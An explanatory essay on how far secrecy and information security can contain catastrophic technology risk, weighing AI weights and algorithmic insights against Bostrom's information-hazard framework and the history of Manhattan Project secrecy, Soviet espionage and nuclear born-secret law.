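# Can secrecy and information security contain catastrophic risk from AI development?

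## Secrecy, leaks and kinds of danger

Secrecy is an old way of controlling dangerous technology. A government or company that knows how to do something harmful keeps the knowledge to itself, checks the people it lets in, and guards the machines and papers that hold the details. The practical side of this is information security, which protects information and the systems that store it from being read, changed or destroyed without permission. States have relied on secrecy and information security for nuclear weapons, germ warfare and codes. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on them too, partly to protect their business and partly because some of what they hold could help someone kill a great many people.

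Secrecy may prevent a catastrophe or only delay it, depending on how long the secret lasts, what its holders do in the meantime, and whether the danger comes from the wrong people getting the technology or from the technology itself.

### What an AI company can keep secret

Today's AI models are enormous lists of numbers, called model weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs are good enough. Anyone who copies the weights and has the hardware can run the model and retrain it for their own purposes. The weights form a large file, which helps defenders because they can keep it on a few well-guarded servers.

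Algorithmic insights are harder to guard. They are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build, such as a new network design or a better way of cleaning training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable insights are also very short. Experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

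Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model at once, but only that model, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model they go on to build, provided they have the chips, the data and the engineers. The engineers may matter more than they seem to, because much engineering skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down. A stolen insight may be of little use to people without that practice.

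A company can also restrict access to a running model. It keeps the weights on its own machines, lets customers send questions over the internet, and decides who may ask and what the model will refuse. This controls how the model is used but doesn't keep its existence secret. A rival can still copy some of the model's abilities by training a second model on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

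Lastly, a model that does research may produce findings that are dangerous in themselves, such as a flaw in software that hospitals and power stations run, or a change that would make a virus spread more easily. Such a finding might fit on a page, and using it would not require the model or any other AI.

Security clearances and compartmentalisation are used to keep secrets in nearly every case, old or new. A security clearance is official permission to see secret information, which a government gives after checking a person's background to lower the chance that they will leak it. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, call people the usual weak point of information systems and conclude that background checks are essential. Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who could leak a secret by giving each person only the knowledge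 their task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting insights, so that fewer people have the complete picture and it exists in fewer places.

### When true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also cause harm, but the truth can correct it, and that remedy is unavailable when the harmful information is true.

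Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by what information is transmitted. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can work out for themselves, such as using nuclear fission to make an explosive. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one item among thousands that are already public. An attacker must search through a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and a warning that singles out the worst of them shortens the search.

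Secrecy therefore takes more than protecting documents. A successful demonstration reveals the most useful fact, that the thing can be done, even if no documents leak. Clumsy suppression can also give information away, because an adversary who notices it will infer that there is something worth finding. On this view, an AI company that announces a model too dangerous to release has already revealed a little of the information.

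### Three ways a guarded technology can do harm

People who want to restrict access to a technology usually worry that a hostile party will obtain it, such as a rival state copying a weapon or a terrorist reading a protocol. Bostrom calls the risk that information strengthens an opponent an "enemy hazard", and security services exist to deal with this kind of risk. If the opponent can get the technology only by stealing it, preventing theft prevents the harm.

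The people who hold the secrets may also misuse them. Secrecy doesn't protect against this and may well make it worse, since it excludes outsiders who might object. Bostrom cites Arthur Kantrowitz's essay *The Weapon of Openness*, which observed that people inside a secret programme gain status and power from their access and so tend to see publication as a threat to the nation. Clearance checks help somewhat against a disloyal employee, but not against the leaders who run them.

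The technology may also do harm regardless of what anyone intends. People often say this of advanced AI and conclude that it hardly matters who has it. If they are right, protecting it from theft leaves most of the danger in place. But the claim is less precise than it sounds, and the two best-known arguments for it are about rather different things.

### Joy's argument

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century in the magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to need large-scale programmes. Joy argued that the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Knowledge alone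 would let small groups and even individuals do what only states had done before, which Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy also raised the danger of self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a tiny machine that copies itself can become many, so a laboratory accident could be as bad as an attack. Governments also could not expect to keep the work inside national laboratories, as they had with much nuclear research, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit and the dangerous uses were hard to separate from the profitable ones.

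Joy rejected defensive shields because a nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet might attack the living things it was meant to protect, and because the defences would not be ready in time. The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, deciding not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge at all. Joy argued that ideas do not need mining or refining, that anyone can copy them, and that they cannot be taken back once they are out.

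Relinquishment only works if each party can check that the others have stopped, and Joy accepted that this would require companies to be far more open than they like. Joy's proposal is therefore no argument for secrecy, and a world of well-guarded private laboratories is close to the opposite of what Joy wanted. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, thought relinquishment hopeless because he believed the developments were inevitable. His *Promise and Peril* (2000) argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

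Joy's essay judged a breakthrough to general-purpose molecular "assemblers" quite likely within twenty years, but none had happened by 2020. Its reasoning about easily obtained, copyable knowledge does not depend on that forecast, but it conflates the fear that somebody malicious will find destruction easy with the fear that somebody well-meaning will have an accident. These dangers call for different precautions.

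### Does "regardless of intent" name one property?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) analyses such fears by picturing invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, some are grey, and a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "By default" means in a world like the present one, where states cannot watch everyone, no authority can make states cooperate on the most serious problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom counts a civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He does not say whether the urn holds a black ball, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

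There are four types of vulnerability in the paper, each with a nickname.

In "easy nukes" (Type 1), destruction becomes easy. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, most people never would. But out of billions of people, a few hundred who each destroyed one city would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The danger grows with both the ease of the method and the destruction it causes. A method that takes five semi-skilled people a year might be tolerable if it produces one small bomb, and fatal if it produces a germ that can kill billions.

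In "safe first strike" (Type 2a), a few powerful actors have strong reasons to use their weapons. For example, two states have arsenals, and whichever attacks first survives. Either might attack without malice, because each has reason to fear that the other will attack first.

In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type 2b), many weak actors each gain a little from doing something slightly harmful. None of them could cause a disaster alone, and hardly any want one.

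"Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) are true accidents, in which the people in charge weigh the risks in the ordinary way, go ahead, and turn out to be wrong. The name comes from a far-fetched scenario in which a physics experiment converts the planet into a strange form of matter. Manhattan Project scientists had to rule out a similar danger, that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Smaller miscalculations have happened. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the device would contribute nothing.

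"Dangerous regardless of intent" covers several properties, and only the strangelet kind of disaster fits the words exactly, because it would happen even in the hands of careful people whom nobody was threatening or racing. With easy nukes, intent matters a great deal, but any particular holder's intent stops mattering once enough people have the method, because somebody among them will want to use it. With a first strike or with warming, the situation people are in makes ordinary motives dangerous. Joy's self-replication is a multiplier that makes a single act reach further, whether the act is malicious or a mistake.

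Secrecy affects each of these dangers differently. If the danger is that destruction becomes easy, secrecy has real value for as long as it holds, because it limits the number of people who could act. Bostrom gives the example of a biological method that at first only specialists in one type of laboratory can carry out. Screening applicants to those laboratories could make a meaningful difference for several years, but it would achieve much less once the method became easy. Bostrom roughly estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers in the world might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because with many of the possible technologies a few such people would be enough.

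Secrecy may do nothing to prevent a first strike, or may do harm, because the states with the motive already have the weapon and each is likely to assume the worst about whatever the other is hiding. It can't help in the warming case, where millions of people carry out the harmful activity openly. A hidden flaw in a technology threatens the people keeping the technology secret before anyone else. Secrecy does stop incautious outsiders from repeating the experiment, but it also excludes the person who might have asked about the lithium.

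AI could fall under more than one of these headings. Misalignment, where a system pursues ends its developers did not intend, looks like an accident. But Bostrom classes the race to build superintelligent machines as a problem of incentives, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The remedy depends largely on whether developers would still launch the system if no rival were close behind. If they would, the remedy is a better understanding of the technology. If not, a secure lead might give them time to wait, which is the strongest argument for secrecy where the danger is an accident.

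### How long a lead lasts

Lead time is the period in which only the original holders have a piece of knowledge or a capability. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the easy bomb and tries to keep it quiet. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he has to explain why, and the explanation spreads the secret. A government ban on physics leads clever students to guess at the reason. Disgruntled employees talk and spies report home. Even if none of this happens, scientists in other countries make the same discovery on their own. The secret can therefore get out through a leak from inside or through independent rediscovery, in which someone outside finds it without a leak.

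A simple model puts the two together. Suppose that *n* people hold the secret, that each of them leaks it at a yearly rate *p*, and that outsiders rediscover it at a yearly rate *r*. The leak rates of the *n* holders add up to *np*, and the secret ends when the first leak or the first rediscovery occurs. If the rates are constant and independent of one another, the chance that the secret still holds after *t* years is e^(−(np + r)t), and the average time until it ends is

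expected lead time = 1 / (np + r).

The leak part of this formula resembles a published model. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) modelled how long a group of conspirators could keep a secret, using parameters estimated from known scandals. A later Grimes paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gave the combined rate for N conspirators as 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to *Np* when leaks are rare. Because known scandals are all secrets that came out, they cannot show how often people keep a secret successfully. The formula here also needs *r* because outsiders can discover a fact of nature for themselves, whereas they can seldom work out a cover-up from first principles.

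The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 200 people hold a secret, and each leaks it at a rate of 0.001 a year, or once in a thousand years of service. Together they leak at a rate of 0.2 a year, or about once in five years. If the field is crowded and outsiders are close behind, so that *r* is 0.5, the expected lead is 1/(0.2 + 0.5), or 1.4 years. Stopping every leak would raise it only to 2 years. If outsiders are unlikely to make the discovery soon, so that *r* is 0.05, the expected lead with the same 200 people is 4 years, and perfect secrecy would raise it to 20. The table adds a middle case in which compartmentalisation has cut the number of holders to 20.

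| Rediscovery rate per year | 200 holders | 20 holders | No leaks at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 0.05 | 4 years | 14 years | 20 years |

In the crowded field, perfect security gains about seven months. For the obscure discovery it gains sixteen years, mostly from cutting the number of people who know about it to a tenth. Vetting that made each of the 200 people a tenth as likely to leak would have the same effect as that cut. These figures fit a rule of thumb that the incubator Nonlinear reports in a digest of writing on information hazards. The rule is to control what people do with dangerous information if others already know it or soon will, and to consider controlling the information itself only when it is rare.

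Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights confer an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. By that account, a single AI company will have secrets in both rows of the table, and some that lose their value faster than those in either row.

Most of the formula's assumptions make the lead look longer than it is. Leak rates probably do not stay constant, and Bostrom suggests that a wider technological gap may speed up leakage, so that a country might never stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. Rediscovery gets easier as the surrounding science advances, so *r* rises with time. The rates of leakage and rediscovery are also not independent, because a rumour that something exists sends outsiders looking for it, and a visible effort to hide it may do the same. In one respect, the formula understates the lead. It treats the lead as over on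 the day that somebody outside learns the secret, but a thief without the hardware or the tacit knowledge may need years to use it.

The formula measures only delay. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" for this reason, but adds that even a month can matter if a technology is dangerous in every month until a defence is ready. The useful quantity is therefore the chance that the defence arrives before the secret ends. Suppose the defence, perhaps a vaccine or a software patch, takes two years. With 200 holders and an *r* of 0.05, perfect secrecy raises the chance from 61 to 90 per cent. In the crowded field, it raises the chance from 25 to 37 per cent. If nobody is working on a defence, the chance is zero in every case.

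Secrecy can also slow the defenders down. People in separate compartments repeat one another's work, and outside experts cannot point out mistakes in work they have never seen. If perfect secrecy lengthens the time needed to build a defence from two years to three, the defence against the obscure discovery still has an 86 per cent chance of being ready in time, compared with 61 per cent for the leaky laboratory. In the crowded field, the chance falls to 22 per cent, below the leaky laboratory's 25 per cent.

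## The Manhattan Project and the Soviet bomb

Leo Szilard, who appears in Bostrom's fictional story about the easy bomb, did try to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing in 1939. Physicists had just discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and had already persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret.

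### Szilard's campaign against publication

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the campaign from letters and interviews. Szilard wanted laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to keep exchanging results privately. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the subject. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and Fermi asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia group's finding that fission releases neutrons.

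The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. He also thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to keep important results from military experts, since the subject was already public. He went along with the plan anyway, as did leading physicists in Britain and a rival group in Washington.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not join the pact to withhold fission results. The team had already published its own evidence that fission releases neutrons, and a mistaken American news release gave them the impression that the main facts were leaking in the United States. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, or that papers circulated among four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. They also needed to publish first to win money for work on nuclear power. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission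 releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The physicist George Thomson then warned the British government, and German physicists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Joliot's decision helped to start official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The campaign did better in 1940, once Europe was at war. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement showed that carbon would make an excellent moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the figure and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon in favor of heavy water, which they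 never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner, at Princeton, to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. Weeks later, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of this process because they had not seen its connection with fission. The outcry helped Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, set up a committee to screen papers before publication. By mid-1940 the committee had stopped the publication of sensitive American research on fission, without any government order.

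The difference between the two years fits the lead-time formula, because two groups found the fission neutrons within weeks of each other, while the carbon measurement was hard enough for a capable laboratory to get wrong.

### What the silence gave away

Breit's committee could hide what the papers contained, but not that they had stopped appearing. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed and concluded that the Americans and British had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

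Flerov's reasoning was sound, but his letter told the Soviet state little that its spies had not already reported. Soviet intelligence had heard of the British and American plans in September 1941. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* that a British report reached Moscow that October, judging a bomb feasible with 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the intelligence was a trap because it was so good. By his account, Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942, after separate information about German work reached him.

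Soviet physicists did not need a spy to give them the idea either. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the defence minister to organise military work on atomic energy. In the same year Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, close to the British figure. They built on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, about critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Peierls had wondered whether he ought to publish it. The German invasion interrupted Zeldovich and Khariton's work before they could publish their own result. Bohr's objection therefore holds for the basic science of the bomb, which several countries were working out at once, but less well for the measurements and engineering that came later.

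### Clearance and compartmentalisation in practice

The US Army took over the American work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. At its peak in 1944 the project employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom built or ran factories that made enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington state. Few of them knew what the factories were for. This compartmentalisation made it possible to employ so many people on a secret project, because most of them could have revealed very little.

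Scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico. Official policy there also limited people to the information their task required, but Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, notes that members of the scientific staff had broader access. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, had argued that scientists could not solve the design problems quickly without talking to one another, and Groves reluctantly accepted this. The design combined nuclear physics, explosives, metallurgy and electronics, so a change in one group's work could disrupt another's.

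This exception allowed some spies to learn much more than others. Oscar Seborer was an army technician in the group that built the electrical circuits for firing the bomb's detonators. He would have known those circuits well, but he probably had no access to the design of the explosive charges and knew nothing about making plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a senior theoretical physicist, attended meetings across the laboratory and knew at least something about every major part of its work. Carr concludes that Fuchs did far more damage than the others. The rule worked quite well on the people it covered, but the laboratory had exempted the scientists who knew the most.

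Security officers tapped telephones and opened letters, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). They did better in Berkeley and Chicago. In Berkeley they monitored scientists whom Soviet agents had approached, and had some of them drafted into the army to get them away from sensitive work. In Chicago they had several suspected informants dismissed.

Secrecy also seems to have worked against Germany, its main target. OSTI reports that no German or Japanese spy got inside the project, although German physicists heard rumours. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that Germany's failure to build a bomb is poor evidence that secrecy worked, because Germans might have had the information and not believed it. But when the British secretly recorded captured German physicists in August 1945, Werner Heisenberg at first refused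 to believe the news of Hiroshima.

### The spies and why vetting missed them

Fuchs, a German refugee in Britain, had offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and passed on British research before he went to Los Alamos. From there he described the plutonium bomb in detail, including its implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium inwards until a chain reaction starts. He also reported that plutonium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, which Soviet scientists could not have measured themselves because they had no plutonium to test. This spontaneous splitting ruled out the simplest design, in which one piece of plutonium is fired into another, because the reaction would start too early.

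In November 1944, Theodore Hall, who was 19, began passing on information about implosion. It was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it let Soviet scientists check one account against the other. David Greenglass, an army machinist, knew the shapes of the explosive charges. Nobody has established what Seborer passed on. Outside Los Alamos, the British physicist Allan Nunn May gave Soviet intelligence what he had learned in Canada and on visits to the project's Chicago laboratory.

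Fuchs had been an open communist as a student in Germany and had risked his life opposing the Nazis. But the Americans relied on Britain's clearance of the scientists it sent, and Britain had let Fuchs work on the bomb despite reports of his communism. Rejecting everyone with a left-wing past would also have excluded many American physicists who had belonged to the Communist Party before the war.

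Most of the spies volunteered out of conviction rather than for money, so a search for debts or suspicious payments would have found little. Background checks are also badly suited to detecting a person who works hard, likes his colleagues and deceives them on principle. Fuchs later described dividing his mind into "two separate compartments", one for his friends and one for his spying. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew that the other two were spying. OSTI considers it highly unlikely that any security system could have kept out every Soviet spy, because the Soviets had so many sympathisers to draw on.

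The spies were identified too late to protect the design. American codebreakers reading Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes did not publicly identify Seborer until 2019, and several sources in the Soviet files are still known only by code names. In the summer of 1944, a stranger who never received a code name left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and walked away. Any leak rate estimated from the known spies is therefore a minimum.

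### How Soviet scientists used the material

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, first saw the intelligence in late 1942. He judged that very good physicists had written the British report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. But he could not tell his colleagues where his knowledge came from, and they credited him with wonderful scientific intuition. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Kurchatov shared some of the intelligence with Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, and let others believe that a separate Soviet group was working on the same problems.

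The Soviets thus compartmentalised what they had stolen, and had to repeat work as a result. Wellerstein adds that Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the material and redid all the work independently. They still followed the American plutonium design for their first bomb because, Khariton told Holloway, they were under pressure to finish quickly.

Estimates of the time this saved are fairly close, though none is exact. OSTI says it was "probably" "at least 12-18 months". The Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's research, gives his view as "months or even years". The Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years in 1994. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists repeated the work and because the largest part of the job was making the fissile material, not designing the bomb.

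The time a stolen design could save was limited, because a country cannot test a plutonium bomb until it has both a design and the plutonium. Suppose the plutonium takes four years to produce. If the designers would have needed five years unaided, stealing the design saves one year. If they would have needed three, it saves nothing, because the plutonium would still take four. The spies also sent some information about the plutonium factories, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of the engineering themselves.

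### Uranium and the American monopoly

There is strong evidence that access to materials determined how quickly the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In August 1945 it did not know where it would get enough uranium. The American-led Combined Development Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves kept this control highly secret. American forces also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control.

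Soviet searchers found another 100 tons hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building the first Soviet experimental reactor, so one store of ore may have saved nearly as much time as the whole spy network. Problems with the first reactor for making plutonium closed it for a year. In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951, according to Soviet records, over 600,000 people worked in the atomic project, roughly half of them looking for or mining uranium. Uranium was never as rare as Groves had believed, so control of the known mines gained time only until others searched hard for new deposits.

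Hiroshima also led Stalin to make the bomb the state's highest priority, which espionage had not done. By the summer of 1945 Soviet intelligence knew the design of the American bomb and the approximate date of its test, but the Soviet project still had only about a thousand people or fewer. In May its leaders had asked for about 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin gave the project top priority on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. Many American scientists argued after the war that the only real secret had been that a bomb would work, and that using it had revealed this. Wellerstein describes the answer Groves would have given, which was that secrecy can make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and does not have to deny a country the bomb for ever. The Soviet case is consistent with both arguments.

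In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that a Soviet bomb built in complete secrecy would probably take 15 to 20 years. Szilard had estimated six years. A US intelligence estimate from October 1946 put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and in September 1948 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

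Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to predict that the Soviet bomb would take longer. Groves knew how tightly he controlled the uranium supply and how hard the factories had been to build. He also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying, but he seems to have left it out of his estimate, and he did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would divert a ruined economy's resources to the bomb. The secrecy that protected the American lead also kept intelligence agencies from readily combining what each knew, which made it harder for the United States to see how short that lead was.

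The United States also made little use of the first months of its atomic monopoly. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Washington and Moscow did not discuss the substance of controlling atomic energy between Hiroshima and June 1946, when United Nations talks on the issue opened. The talks failed. He doubts that an earlier approach would have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb, but thinks it might have left less mistrust.

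### The Smyth Report

The United States also published much of what it had been guarding. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, which the Nuclear Museum's *Smyth Report* reproduces in part. The account described the work at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, explained the physics of fission and chain reactions, and showed which ways of producing fissile material had succeeded. Smyth wrote *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* for scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens, and warned them that secrecy had forced him to omit "many interesting developments". One of these was implosion, which Soviet intelligence already knew about.

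The scientists behind the publication thought that a democracy needed the facts to decide what to do about the bomb. Groves wanted a clear line between what people could and could not discuss. He believed that newspapers would soon work out the general picture, and that only the details needed protecting. Critics replied that a newcomer lacked precisely that general picture, and would learn from it which expensive routes were worth trying.

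Information was hard to retract once it had been published. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that by-products of fission had absorbed so many neutrons that they almost stopped the Hanford reactors. Manhattan Project staff cut that sentence from the next edition. Soviet translators worked mainly from the later edition, but they compared the two and restored the sentence, which the deletion had marked as important. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed it in the Russian text in 1948.

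### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

One possible danger of the bomb was the same whoever owned it. In 1942 Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread across the planet. Hans Bethe, who would lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, took it more seriously and, according to the writer Pearl Buck, thought all work should stop if there were even the slightest chance of it.

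Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the best-known version of the calculation in a classified Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy that hot air loses. Fast electrons give off radiation as nuclei deflect them, and because air is transparent, most of this radiation escapes without heating anything nearby. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the radiation carries it away.

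Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would react, whatever their speed, although electrical repulsion normally keeps slow ones apart. They also assumed that the energy of each reaction stayed where it was released. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature, though at around 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times as large. Heating a large enough volume of air to that temperature would have taken bombs far bigger than any under consideration. In so large a volume, a further effect, in which hot electrons pass energy to light, would have increased the losses.

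The report concluded that the spread of the reaction was "unreasonable to expect", but recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

The physicists had reached their decision before the July 1945 test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites Bethe's 1991 account that they already knew igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Fermi jokingly took bets on it. Yet James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

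They were right. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a fuller analysis, which found that no explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans in their natural state. Even an ocean with twenty times its natural amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would have needed an explosion of 20 million megatons. But the people at risk in 1945 could not check the reasoning or refuse the risk, and no amount of protection against spies would have made them safer. A few people who badly wanted the bomb to work also decided whether it was safe to test. They included able critics of one another's work, which was a substantial safeguard, but physicists from the same small community failed to foresee the lithium reaction in the 1954 Castle Bravo test.

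Secrecy also kept other questions from reaching the people who could have decided them. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman to consider the moral questions of using the bomb. Groves and the military tried to keep the petition from reaching him, partly to protect the project's secrecy, according to the Nuclear Museum.

A wider review might have raised concerns like those in a 1946 letter from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high-pressure physics. Before the American tests at Bikini Atoll, he asked whether an underwater explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics and did not really expect a catastrophe. But he was bothered by how weak the case for running "even the slightest risk" looked to an outsider, and by how the public would react if it later learned that the scientists had relied on it.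 His letter reached Groves, but there is no clear sign that it changed the plans.

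## Nuclear weapon designs after 1945

Anyone who read the Smyth Report in 1945 learned that a bomb would work and which methods of producing its fissile material had succeeded. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and estimates that together they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

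The basic idea of the bomb was public throughout those years, so something else kept nuclear weapons rare. Possible reasons include secrecy about the details, the difficulty of getting bomb material, the practical skill the work demands, and most governments not wanting a bomb.

### Secret from birth

The main American law on nuclear secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act. Its first version, in 1946, ended the wartime collaboration with Britain. The 1954 version defines a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and using those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an official booklet, traces the law to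 a belief that only extraordinary measures would slow the spread of weapons this destructive.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, whereas a document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. Lawyers call this principle "born secret" or "classified at birth". It applies even to a private citizen who has never held a clearance or seen a secret document. The New York Law Journal quotes a brief in which the government explained that Congress wanted officials to have time to judge the importance of new information before it spread. Ordinary secrecy rules cover leaks by people who already hold a secret. The born-secret rule also applies to people who rediscover it, though it cannot be used to silence them outside the United States.

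The main court test of the rule was *United States v. Progressive*. The journalist Howard Morland had written an article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Morland said that all the sources were public. According to LSD.law's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, a case summary for law students, the magazine submitted the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the department found Restricted Data in it. On 9 March 1979 a federal court in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article. On 28 March Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, issued an injunction against publication.

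Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought Morland's article was different because it contained technical data rather than history, and because a specific law covered it. The magazine replied that publication would not cause the "immediate, direct, and irreparable harm" that might justify a ban.

The government dropped the case before trial, and the article appeared in November 1979. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, other newspapers had published the information by then. There was therefore little left to protect. Christianson's *U.S. v. The Progressive* adds that none of the articles had the technical detail needed to design a weapon, and that the government wanted to avoid a huge and probably unpopular legal fight with the press.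 Because the case ended early, it did not settle whether the government can lawfully use the born-secret rule to silence someone who has used only public sources.

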